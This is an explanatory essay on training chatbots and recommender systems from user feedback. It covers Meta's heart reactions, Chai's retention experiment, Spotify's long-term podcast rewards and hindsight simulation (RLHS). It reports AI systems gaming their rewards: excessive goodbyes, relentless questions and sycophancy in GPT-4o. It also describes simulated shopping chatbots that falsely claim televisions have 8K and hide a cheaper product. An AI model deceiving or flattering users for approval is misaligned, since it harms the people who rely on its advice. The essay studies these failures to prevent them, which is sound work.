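Part of Zuckerberg's argument is that users know their own circumstances, which a hired rater does not. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that raters in ordinary RLHF follow guidelines, so the model learns preferences that researchers have defined. They would rather the model learn from the people who use the chatbot.

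Users also have a claim to decide what counts as help. To train a system for long-term benefit, someone has to define a good life. Anderson and colleagues suggest less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These can conflict, as when someone leaves a secure job to write novels, makes progress and still regrets leaving. A developer who trains on several of these outcomes has to decide how much each one counts for millions of people who would each choose differently. Even Anderson and colleagues, who want systems to aim at well-being, would make that mode optional and let users overrule its advice.

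Present approval also gives developers more to learn from than a delayed outcome does. Suppose a user receives 300 answers in a month and then cancels. The cancellation is one observation, and it doesn't show which answer was at fault. If the user had accepted or rejected each answer, the developer would have 300 observations, each attached to a particular answer. Users can supply such observations without filling in a rating form. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, called manual rating "unnatural and cumbersome" and trained chatbots on cues in people's ordinary replies, such as laughter and sentiment. They also ran into a common problem with easily collected signals, which is that a model can maximize the signal without conversing well. One model that was rewarded for asking questions, with no penalty for drifting away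 from normal language, asked nothing but questions.

On-the-spot judgement works best in programming. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit and lets them accept it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that they trained it on which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. According to Cursor, this training produced a model that interrupted programmers less, making 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted those suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing successive versions and converting users' responses into rewards.

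However, users can judge fewer tasks immediately than it seems. Code that runs today may be hard to maintain next year. A person who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long document cannot see what the summary left out. Immediate approval is most reliable when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it and the check reveals mistakes.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a response would receive one. They then trained a large language model on three rewards together. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

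The team compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one (from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,280). The model's tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher.

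The version with the higher weight also started saying goodbye too often, sometimes turn after turn. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward hacking, but nearly the opposite of what critics of engagement fear, since training on approval pushed the chatbot toward ending conversations.

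Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. A user whose share of hearted responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up share was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot will probably give more hearts and come back more often. The A/B test measured hearts, so it does not show whether training for them brings people back.

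### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to optimise these conversations for engagement and entertainment. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

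The researchers needed a label for every chatbot reply, showing whether it had engaged the user. They took the labels from behaviour that the app already recorded:

- **The conversation continues.** A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. With $K=2$, a conversation with ten chatbot replies yields eight engaging ones, and the last two count as failures.
- **The user does not retry.** The app has a button that asks for a different reply. A reply counts as engaging if the user leaves the button alone.
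- **Both.** The reply has to pass both tests.

For each label they trained a small reward model to predict, from the recent conversation, the probability $P(y=1)$ that a reply would earn it. When a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app displayed the one with the highest prediction:

$$r^{*} = \underset{r\,\in\,\{r_1,\,r_2,\,r_3,\,r_4\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(y=1 \mid r,\ \text{conversation so far}).$$

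If the four predictions were 0.71, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.58, the user saw the third reply. This method, *best-of-N sampling*, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged, so it is a milder form of optimisation than the reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT. Its horizon is also very short, because the continuation label covers the next couple of messages and the retry label covers only the reply itself.

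The early tests support the claim that plentiful feedback is valuable. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies lengthened conversations by about 11 percentage points more, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about 5. Explicit ratings were much less useful. The app requested a star rating for only 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings users gave were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

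For the main test, Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to the three reward models and to a chatbot without one, and recorded who was still using the app over the next 30 days. The changes are relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| The reward model predicts that | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
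| the user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| both happen | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way. They are also relative gains, so if 10 in every 100 users of the plain chatbot had remained after a month, a 30% gain would mean 13 remained. The advantage was still growing when the test ended. It rose with the logarithm of time, so it grew about as much between days 6 and 30 as between days 1 and 5.

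The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The model that predicted retries barely affected conversation length, but its retention gain was roughly twice as large. This is good evidence for the present-approval view, because users judge a reply when they ask for a different one, but not when they simply continue the conversation. It is less clear why this immediate judgement was the better guide to what users would do a month later. All three reward models cut retries by a similar amount, so fewer unwanted replies cannot alone explain the difference. The margins for "does not retry" and "both" overlap, so it is uncertain whether combining the labels helped.

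The result is also evidence against using conversation length as a proxy for retention. The paper's abstract links its 30% retention gain to conversations up to 70% longer, but in the 30-day test, the reward model that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure welfare, such as whether users felt better or worse after the month or were glad to have spent the time. Someone who opens the app on day 30 because it is fun counts the same toward retention as someone who opens it because they cannot stop. The length measure also excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones (0.1% ran past 5,000) made the average unstable. The exclusion is statistically sound, but it removes the conversations where information about the user's welfare would be most useful.

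### What OpenAI optimises for

Chai's researchers said openly that they wanted engagement. By contrast, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) puts less weight on time spent or clicks than on whether users leave having done what they came for. The company says less time in the product is often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It promised to get better at measuring long-term usefulness, not just whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

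OpenAI relied heavily on present approval before promising to rely on it less. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that the company had trained its GPT-4o model on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to the report, staff called the method "local user preference optimization", and some of them warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

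Return rates also mattered inside the company. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When the product team began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

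The public statement and the reporting are compatible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it watches return rates. The company can use those rates to influence a model without including return visits in the training reward. OpenAI has explained that it tries promising candidates on a small share of users and compares those users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that builds several candidates and releases the one with the best return rate is optimising for returns, in the same way that Chai's app optimised for engagement by choosing among four replies. Choosing between whole models happens far less often, but the choice applies to every user.

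### How far retention makes a company look ahead

Critics of present approval object that a company that profits from pleasing people today has no reason to care about next year. The natural reply is that it does have a reason, because it wants to keep its customers. OpenAI makes this argument about subscriptions, reasoning that people who get real help will choose to keep paying.

The arithmetic partly supports the reply. If a subscription costs $p$ a month and each subscriber has a probability $s$ of staying another month, the expected revenue from a new subscriber is a discounted return of $p/(1-s)$, with $s$ in place of the discount factor γ.

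At $8 a month, the US price of the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, a subscriber with a hypothetical 90% chance of staying each month is worth $80, and one with a 95% chance is worth $160. Halving cancellations doubles the revenue, which is a strong reason to avoid disappointing people. The Chai experiment shows that this can change what a company builds. A team that looked only at conversation length would have picked the continuation label, but the 30-day figures favored a label that also counted retries.

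However, if 90% of users stay each month, the company's effective horizon is only ten months, and a consequence that arrives after two years has a weight of about 0.08. Even within the horizon, a bad outcome costs the company nothing unless the user notices it, connects it with the chatbot and leaves because of it. A programmer whose tool keeps introducing bugs will probably do all three, but someone who took bad advice about a marriage may never connect the outcome with the chatbot.

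Retention targets can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anderson and colleagues point out that they favour continued use even where a user would be better off with less. For example, a companion chatbot that helps a lonely person make friends may lose that person as a customer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the flattering version of April 2025 stood out in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

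Advertising makes the incentive worse. An extra message from a subscriber on an ad-free plan costs the company money and earns it nothing more, but when ads appear below answers, each further answer is another chance to show one. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of such ads for US adults on the free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive plans. The company pledged that ads would not influence answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI says free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

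In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that it saw no effect from the pilot on its measures of consumer trust, and by May it was planning to extend the pilot to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Those measures might not reveal a gradual drift towards answers that keep people talking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI has pledged not to do this, so the dispute is over whether it will keep its pledges when money is short.

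Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still losing subscribers at a troubling rate. A company with such financial concerns has reason to make its product both more useful and more ingratiating, and either change may raise return rates. The 5% goal of October 2025 was also due in less than three months, a much shorter horizon than subscriptions would justify.

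Some limits on engagement apply whether or not a company thinks they serve its interest. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to show such reminders at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. These reminders interrupt long sessions but do not change the training reward.

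The retention reply is therefore strongest for products like Cursor's, where customers can see failures within weeks and know what caused them. It is weakest for AI companions and personal advisers, because their mistakes may take years to appear and users may keep coming back in the meantime.

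## The view that systems should optimise measured long-run outcomes

A company can include later outcomes in the reward instead of only watching return rates, so that the system learns from what users do over the following weeks. Most of the working examples are recommender systems. The researchers who build them argue that clicks are a poor guide to lasting use, and that a company with records of millions of users can estimate what a recommendation leads to and use that estimate to choose what to recommend.

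The main difficulty is noise. One recommendation accounts for a tiny part of what a person hears in two months, and Maystre and colleagues compare measuring its effect on total listening to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Credit is also hard to assign. A listener may find a podcast through search and keep up with it because the home page shows it again each week. Different teams run search and the home page, and each optimises its own immediate results. Spotify's researchers made the problem manageable by asking only how much recommending a show increases later listening to that show.

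### How Spotify credits a recommendation with later listening

In Spotify's model, one step is a day. A show earns a reward of 1 for each day the user listens to it, regardless of how long they listen. In the theory, users leave the service with a fixed probability each day, and the probability that they stay is the discount factor γ. Real users don't leave at a constant rate, so the working system weights 60 days equally and ignores everything after that. The researchers chose 60 days because it is long enough for a listening habit to form and short enough to test.

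The system describes each user in three parts:

- **Tastes.** A list of numbers, learned from past listening, that changes slowly. It might record a liking for true crime.
- **Context.** Fast-changing facts such as the time of day and recent activity in the app.
- **History with each show.** A set of running averages of the days on which the user listened to it.

Each running average $z$ follows the rule $z_{t+1} = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_t$, where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the user listened on day $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the weight on past days decays. Using several values of $\alpha$ distinguishes listeners who would look alike on a single average. Someone who played a show for the first time yesterday scores 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.1 at α = 0.9. Someone who listened daily for a month and then stopped for a week scores about 0.01 and 0.46, respectively.

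Three assumptions then split the problem into one smaller problem per show. The first is that the total reward is the sum of the rewards from individual shows. The second is that recommending one show does not affect later listening to another. Maystre and colleagues accept that this is not strictly true, since a good recommendation may replace other listening and a bad one may annoy the user into closing the app. The assumption also removes one incentive to reshape a listener's tastes, because a recommendation gets no credit if the change increases listening to other shows. The third is that a recommendation affects later listening only through the user's updated history with the show. Once two people with the same tastes have both played a show for the first time, it makes no difference that one found it on the home page and the other through search.

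Under these assumptions, the value of recommending a show, above a baseline that is the same for every show, is

$$\big[P(\text{listen}\mid\text{recommended})-P(\text{listen}\mid\text{not recommended})\big]\times\big[1+V(z^{+})-V(z^{-})\big].$$

$V$ is the expected number of later days on which the user will listen to the show, $z^{+}$ is the user's history with the show after listening today, and $z^{-}$ is that history after not listening. The first bracket counts only listening that the recommendation causes, so recommending a daily news podcast to someone who already plays it every morning scores close to zero. The second bracket counts today's listening and the additional days of listening that follow from it.

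The formula becomes simpler for shows the user has never played. Spotify chose promotions for a group of users but did not display them, and these users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as users who saw the promotion. The system can therefore give the recommendation nearly all the credit and treat the terms without it as zero:

$$\text{score} = \text{clickiness}\times(1+\text{stickiness}).$$

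*Clickiness* is the probability that the user plays the show if the app recommends it. Spotify already had a model that predicted this. *Stickiness* is the expected number of days the user will return to the show. To estimate it, the researchers took everyone who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app, counted their return days, and fitted a linear model that predicts the count from a person's tastes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of playing one show and would return to it on one day. The user has a 6% chance of playing another and would return to it on nine days. Counting the first day, the first show scores 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 and the second scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the system recommends the second, even though the user is less likely to play it.

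Answering the narrower question also takes far less data. Maystre and colleagues could not distinguish two recommendation policies by users' total podcast listening, even with 2.56 million recommendations. The standard error was more than 350 times that of their own method, so the broad measure would need over 120,000 times as much data to be as precise. The live tests are important because this reduction in data depends on the three assumptions.

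| Test | Length | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation on the home-page banner | One week, then 60 days of follow-up | Minutes spent on the recommended show | +81% |
| | | Days spent listening to it | +32% |
| A row of recommended shows on the home page | Nine weeks | All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| | | Minutes from newly discovered podcasts, first six weeks | +6.2% |
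| | | Users who made a lasting discovery | +5.4% |

In both tests, the comparison group received the shows they were most likely to play. The banner results cover the 63% of users for whom the policies' choices differed. First plays fell among these users, so later listening came at the expense of some immediate success. Predicted return days matched the observed ones almost exactly, although the model had learned partly from people who found shows through search. This is good evidence for the third assumption.

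The 1.7% gain is more important than the 81%. It covers all podcast listening, so the new policy did more than move people from one podcast to another, and it came from reordering a single row. The figure does not show whether the extra listening replaced music or sleep. The gain also took weeks to build up, so a short test would have understated it. For shows that a user already knows, Maystre and colleagues only analysed past data and did not run an experiment.

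### Predicting the outcome before it arrives

Because a new show has no complete 60-day listening records, Spotify's first long-term system gave every new show the same default stickiness and could not distinguish promising releases from poor ones for two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) predict the full reward from the part observed so far.

1. **Partial records.** Each listener has a row of 60 entries, with a 1 for every day of listening and a 0 for every other day. For someone who discovered the show ten days ago, the first ten entries are known.
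2. **Lessons from older shows.** Complete records of earlier shows give the usual level of listening on each day, how closely early and late listening go together, and how much individual listeners differ.
3. **An updated estimate.** The system combines these patterns with the new show's partial records to estimate listening on all 60 days, along with its uncertainty. It repeats this as more days arrive.
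4. **A choice.** The full algorithm draws a random value from the plausible range for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, *Thompson sampling*, gives uncertain shows a chance to prove themselves. The version in Spotify's live test left out the random draw and ranked shows by the best estimate.

With only one early measurement, the third step reduces to a short formula. If $n$ listeners were active on an average of $\bar{x}$ of their first ten days, the estimated 60-day total is

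$$\hat{R} = \mu_R + \frac{c}{v+s/n}\,(\bar{x}-\mu_x).$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_R$ are the ten-day and 60-day averages for older shows, $v$ is how much shows vary in early listening, $c$ is how strongly early listening varies with the total, and $s$ is the variation between listeners. With invented values of $\mu_x=2$, $\mu_R=6$, $v=1$, $c=3$ and $s=20$, a new show whose listeners average three active days gets an estimate of 7.5 if it has 20 listeners and almost 9 if it has 2,000. The estimate is lower with fewer listeners because more of the good start could be luck.

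Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulations built from 8.77 million real listening records. One rival system used an early signal, whether the listener came back the next day, and it kept choosing poor shows however long it ran. Another learned only from complete records and did about as badly until day 60. The new method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data at once. Without the patterns learned from older shows, the new method did about as badly as the system that used only complete records. An early measurement used in place of a late outcome is called a *surrogate*, and the surrogate in this method is valid only while new shows gain and lose listeners the way older shows did.

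The live test ran for two months on Spotify, which has hundreds of millions of users, and compared the method with the company's earlier long-term system. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation rose by nearly 30%, and listening days and minutes over the next 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days per recommendation rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, but discoveries fell slightly. These measures cover only listening that began with a click on the recommendation, so they don't measure the effect on total use. Spotify then adopted the method for podcast recommendations across the service.

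### Whole pages and auctions

YouTube's home page shows many videos together, and the appeal of each depends on the others. Researchers call such a set a *slate*. Choosing ten videos from 100 candidates allows about 17 trillion slates, far too many to learn a value for each. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents SlateQ, a method that instead learns the long-term value of single videos and calculates a slate's value from them.

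SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one video from a slate before seeing a new one. It also assumes that the user's engagement and later behaviour depend only on the video picked, and that the ignored ones leave no trace. The long-term value of slate $A$ for a user in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i),$$

where $P(i\mid s,A)$ is the probability that the user picks video $i$, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the engagement from watching it plus the discounted engagement that follows. Picking nothing counts as one of the options. If a user has a 30% chance of picking a video worth 10, a 20% chance of picking one worth 30, and a 50% chance of picking nothing, which is worth 4, the slate is worth 3 + 6 + 2 = 11.

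The system learns the value of each video by temporal-difference learning, updating its estimate when the user next sees a slate. Visits to YouTube are irregular, so Ie and colleagues discount future rewards by the time between visits instead of the number of visits.

Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on a small share of YouTube's traffic for three weeks, comparing it with a model that had the same inputs and structure but optimised immediate engagement. SlateQ increased the time users spent engaged in a session. The gain was consistent and statistically significant, but they plot it over time without stating an overall figure.

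Meta had less freedom to redesign its system, because it chooses many recommendations, including ads, by auction. Each candidate gets a score $f$, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a *conversion*, the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a subscription. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, kept the auction score and added a long-term term. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

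$$(1-\alpha)\,f(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted number of conversions to expect from showing item $a$ now and letting the old auction make every later choice. This is *one-step policy improvement*, which Spotify's system also uses. It estimates how good each choice would be if nothing else changed, and then shifts towards the better choices.

Adding the new term cannot reduce long-run conversions if the values of $Q$ are exact, though a real system has only estimates. Suppose the term changes the winner from item A to item B. Item A had the higher auction score, so B can win only if it has a higher $Q$. Each changed choice therefore raises expected conversions, and a standard result in dynamic programming extends this from single choices to the whole sequence.

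Although Xu and colleagues set α as high as 0.96, auction scores are so much larger than $Q$ that the long-term term supplied at most 8% of the total. They chose this limit because the auctions bring in much of the revenue. The system kept 15 days of each user's history, which the researchers treat as equivalent to a daily γ of about 0.8. That gives an effective horizon of only five days, and a conversion two weeks away has a weight of about 0.04. In a six-week test with 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4–10% while the number of recommendations shown stayed about the same.

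### Adding what users say

All of these systems learn from behaviour. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, added survey answers to the reward of a large Google recommender. The survey asked users to give an item they had recently watched or read a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as satisfied. Only about 2% of users responded, and about one in several thousand interactions had a rating.

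To fill the gaps, the team trained a second model to predict the probability that a user would be satisfied with an item. Its inputs were the user's history, the context and the item. Most real answers were favourable, so a careless model could have predicted satisfaction every time, and the researchers gave unfavourable answers extra weight in training to prevent this. The recommender's reward was then

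$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}\text{engagement}\times p & \text{if } p>0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of satisfaction. Ten minutes of viewing counts as 9 if $p$ is 0.9 and as nothing if $p$ is 0.7. The cut-off turned out to matter. Multiplying by $p$ alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but produced no significant rise in satisfying engagement.

The live test ran for more than a month and used the same recommender with an engagement-only reward as the comparison. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. A separate model classified engagement as satisfying or unsatisfying, so these figures are partly predictions. The users' own actions are firmer evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%, although the reward did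 not include dismissals. The changes are small, but the test altered only one of several components that propose items for the final ranking.

Netflix also trains on a substitute for the outcome it wants. It judges members' long-term satisfaction largely by whether they keep their monthly subscriptions, but that measure is too slow and insensitive to train on directly. Its engineers therefore base a *proxy reward* on behaviour they can observe sooner and check the results in live tests. Netflix (2024) describes a recurring problem in which a better model earns more proxy reward but leaves members less satisfied in the long term. The engineers treat the model's improvement as real and adjust the proxy until the live results improve too. This is a sensible way to catch reward hacking, but it can correct only the errors that show up in the live tests.

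### Whether a returning user is better off

Apart from Google's survey term, every reward above measures use or purchases, so they all share the weakness of Chai's retention figures, which count a user who cannot stop the same as one who enjoys the app. A longer horizon can make this worse, because a system that finds something a person cannot resist gains one click if it is trained on clicks, but can gain up to 60 times as much if it is trained on 60 days of listening. Stickiness directly measures how habit-forming a show is, and Spotify's researchers say they want to help listeners form habits.

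Practitioners reply that people come back to what they enjoy. Maystre and colleagues treat a listener's choice to return as a sign of enjoyment, and Ie and colleagues treat engagement as a sign of some form of satisfaction. The Spotify tests partly support this reply. A misleading title can attract a first play but will rarely bring a listener back ten times, and the long-term policy produced fewer first plays but more listening. A reward can also be designed to limit excess. Spotify's reward counts days, so a third hour of listening in one day adds nothing. The banner test raised the median user's listening by more than 80%, so the average gain did not come from a few people listening for very long hours. SlateQ's reward has no such daily limit because it counts engagement itself.

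Xu and colleagues defend their method differently, arguing that it is not tied to conversions and that choosing the measure is a matter of reward design. This is true, but in saying so they concede the objection. The same algorithm would optimise users' welfare if someone could supply a daily measure of it, but nobody has.

Christakopoulou and colleagues used Google data to compare more than two million survey answers with the share of each item that the user had finished. People who finished more tended to be more satisfied, but people who had finished the same share gave very different ratings. Knowing which item a user was rating also predicted the rating better than knowing how long they had spent on it. These ratings cover single items rather than months of use, but they are still evidence against inferring satisfaction directly from engagement.

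Adding surveys therefore changes what the system can learn, because it can now lose reward for time that a user spent but did not value. Measures of use alone do not allow this. Surveys also give users a say in what counts as a good result, as the defenders of present approval want, while the return still includes rewards from later steps.

However, Google's formula multiplies satisfaction by engagement, so more use still tends to produce a higher reward. For example, 120 minutes of viewing with $p$ at 0.8 gives a reward of 96, while 60 minutes at 0.95 gives 57. The formula gives no reward when a user closes the app and goes to bed, even if the user is glad of it the next morning. The survey also covers one item at a time, and a person may honestly give every video five stars and still regret the month's viewing. Telling a good habit from a compulsion would require a survey that covers the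 whole period and a reward that can rise when use falls.

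## The view that answers should be judged after their consequences

A survey about a whole period lets people take later events into account. The hindsight view applies the same idea to single answers. The student with the incomplete study plan would rate the chatbot's reply after the exam instead of right after reading it. Each answer still gets one reward, so training can keep its one-step episodes, and the student weighs the early annoyance against the later benefit when choosing a rating.

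Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the case for this view. They start from the observation that advice mostly helps or harms people through what they do with it. Someone who rates advice on the spot is therefore rating a forecast, and the advice has already shaped that forecast. A chatbot trained on such ratings can score higher by raising expectations than by improving results. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes because it would be costly, and ethically doubtful, to let real people suffer the effects of bad advice. (In research on AI agents the word often means something else. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it means working out which of an agent's steps led to success once the task is over.)

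### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a conversation ends and the person then acts for $N$ more steps. The utility of what follows is the discounted return over those steps, with rewards that measure how good each result is by that person's own preferences. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility to expect if the world is really in state $s$ and the person acts on $z$. The two values are then

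$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

The foresight value averages over $b$, the person's own beliefs about the world. The hindsight value averages over $P_W$, the beliefs of a *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes and may be a language model. The state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because a misled person will still make the misled choice. In the foresight value, though, $z$ also determines how well the person expects that choice to turn out, and Liang and colleagues want to keep this second effect out of the rating.

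In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three, priced at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, and the chatbot's product data list all three as 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the first and third had 8K. The customer bought the first, glad to save $465 over the third. A chatbot trained with hindsight answered that none of them had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

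A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure (an invented figure) of getting 8K, its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0 for the honest answer. A perfect world model gives the false claim a hindsight value of −1. A poor one that assigns a 30% chance to 8K gives it 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the honest answer.

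Simulated outcomes can therefore help even when the world model is imperfect. As long as the designer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, the world model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a more persuasive falsehood has no advantage. It does have one under immediate ratings, where raising the customer's confidence from 95% to 99% raises the foresight value to 0.98.

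This protection is only partial. A world model that put the chance of 8K above 50% would reward the false claim. Because the advice affects which product the customer buys, training can still teach the chatbot to recommend products that the world model overrates. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that every extended warranty will pay off, the chatbot will learn to sell warranties.

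Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rater misses by looking back over a limited period. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when $N=0$, which the paper describes as ordinary RLHF, and about 1.1 when $N=20$. The formula covers only what happens after the cut-off, so errors in the simulated outcomes are additional.

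### From advice to training

In the shopping task, Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played the customer. Each comparison went through these steps:

1. The customer, who has a fixed requirement, asks the chatbot about three products. The customer cannot see the features and in some scenarios cannot see the prices either.
2. The customer reasons about the advice in writing, then buys one of the products or nothing.
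3. The simulation reveals an outcome. Under *partial hindsight* the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. Under *oracle hindsight* the customer gets all of it.
4. The customer does this with the chatbots of two shops and picks the shop with the more satisfying service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices. They either fit a reward model and use PPO, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the chatbot so that, relative to its starting point, preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

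In the ordinary-RLHF comparison, the same simulated customer chose between the shops without seeing an outcome. No people took part in either version of the training. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each was trained on 10,000 comparisons and validated on another 1,000, and the researchers generated 1,200 test scenarios.

To measure *true utility*, Liang and colleagues gave a score of 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature, and 1 if it had the feature. If the customer also cared about price, a product with the feature instead scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. For example, buying an 8K television for $1,860 when the cheapest cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

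As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. By the end of PPO training, Llama-2-7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for true utility, with satisfaction measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With partial hindsight, utility reached +0.18 and satisfaction stayed high. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, as did both models under DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the gap between satisfaction and utility under immediate feedback was wider with PPO, which keeps generating and scoring new answers, than with DPO, which learns from a fixed set.

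Liang and colleagues acknowledge that training with partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. The product data listed two suitable machines, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight confirms that the racks adjust but gives no information about the cheaper machine, so the chatbot is not penalized for the omission.

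The shopping training also affected accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models. In the version used here, each question has one true and one false option. Training on immediate feedback made the chatbots less accurate than they had been before the shopping training, while training with hindsight made them more accurate. The published version of the paper, *RLHS* (2026), adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, where hindsight training again had better results than RLHF. It also adds two benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM, on which the hindsight-trained models consistently did better than the alternatives.

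### Two ratings from the same buyer

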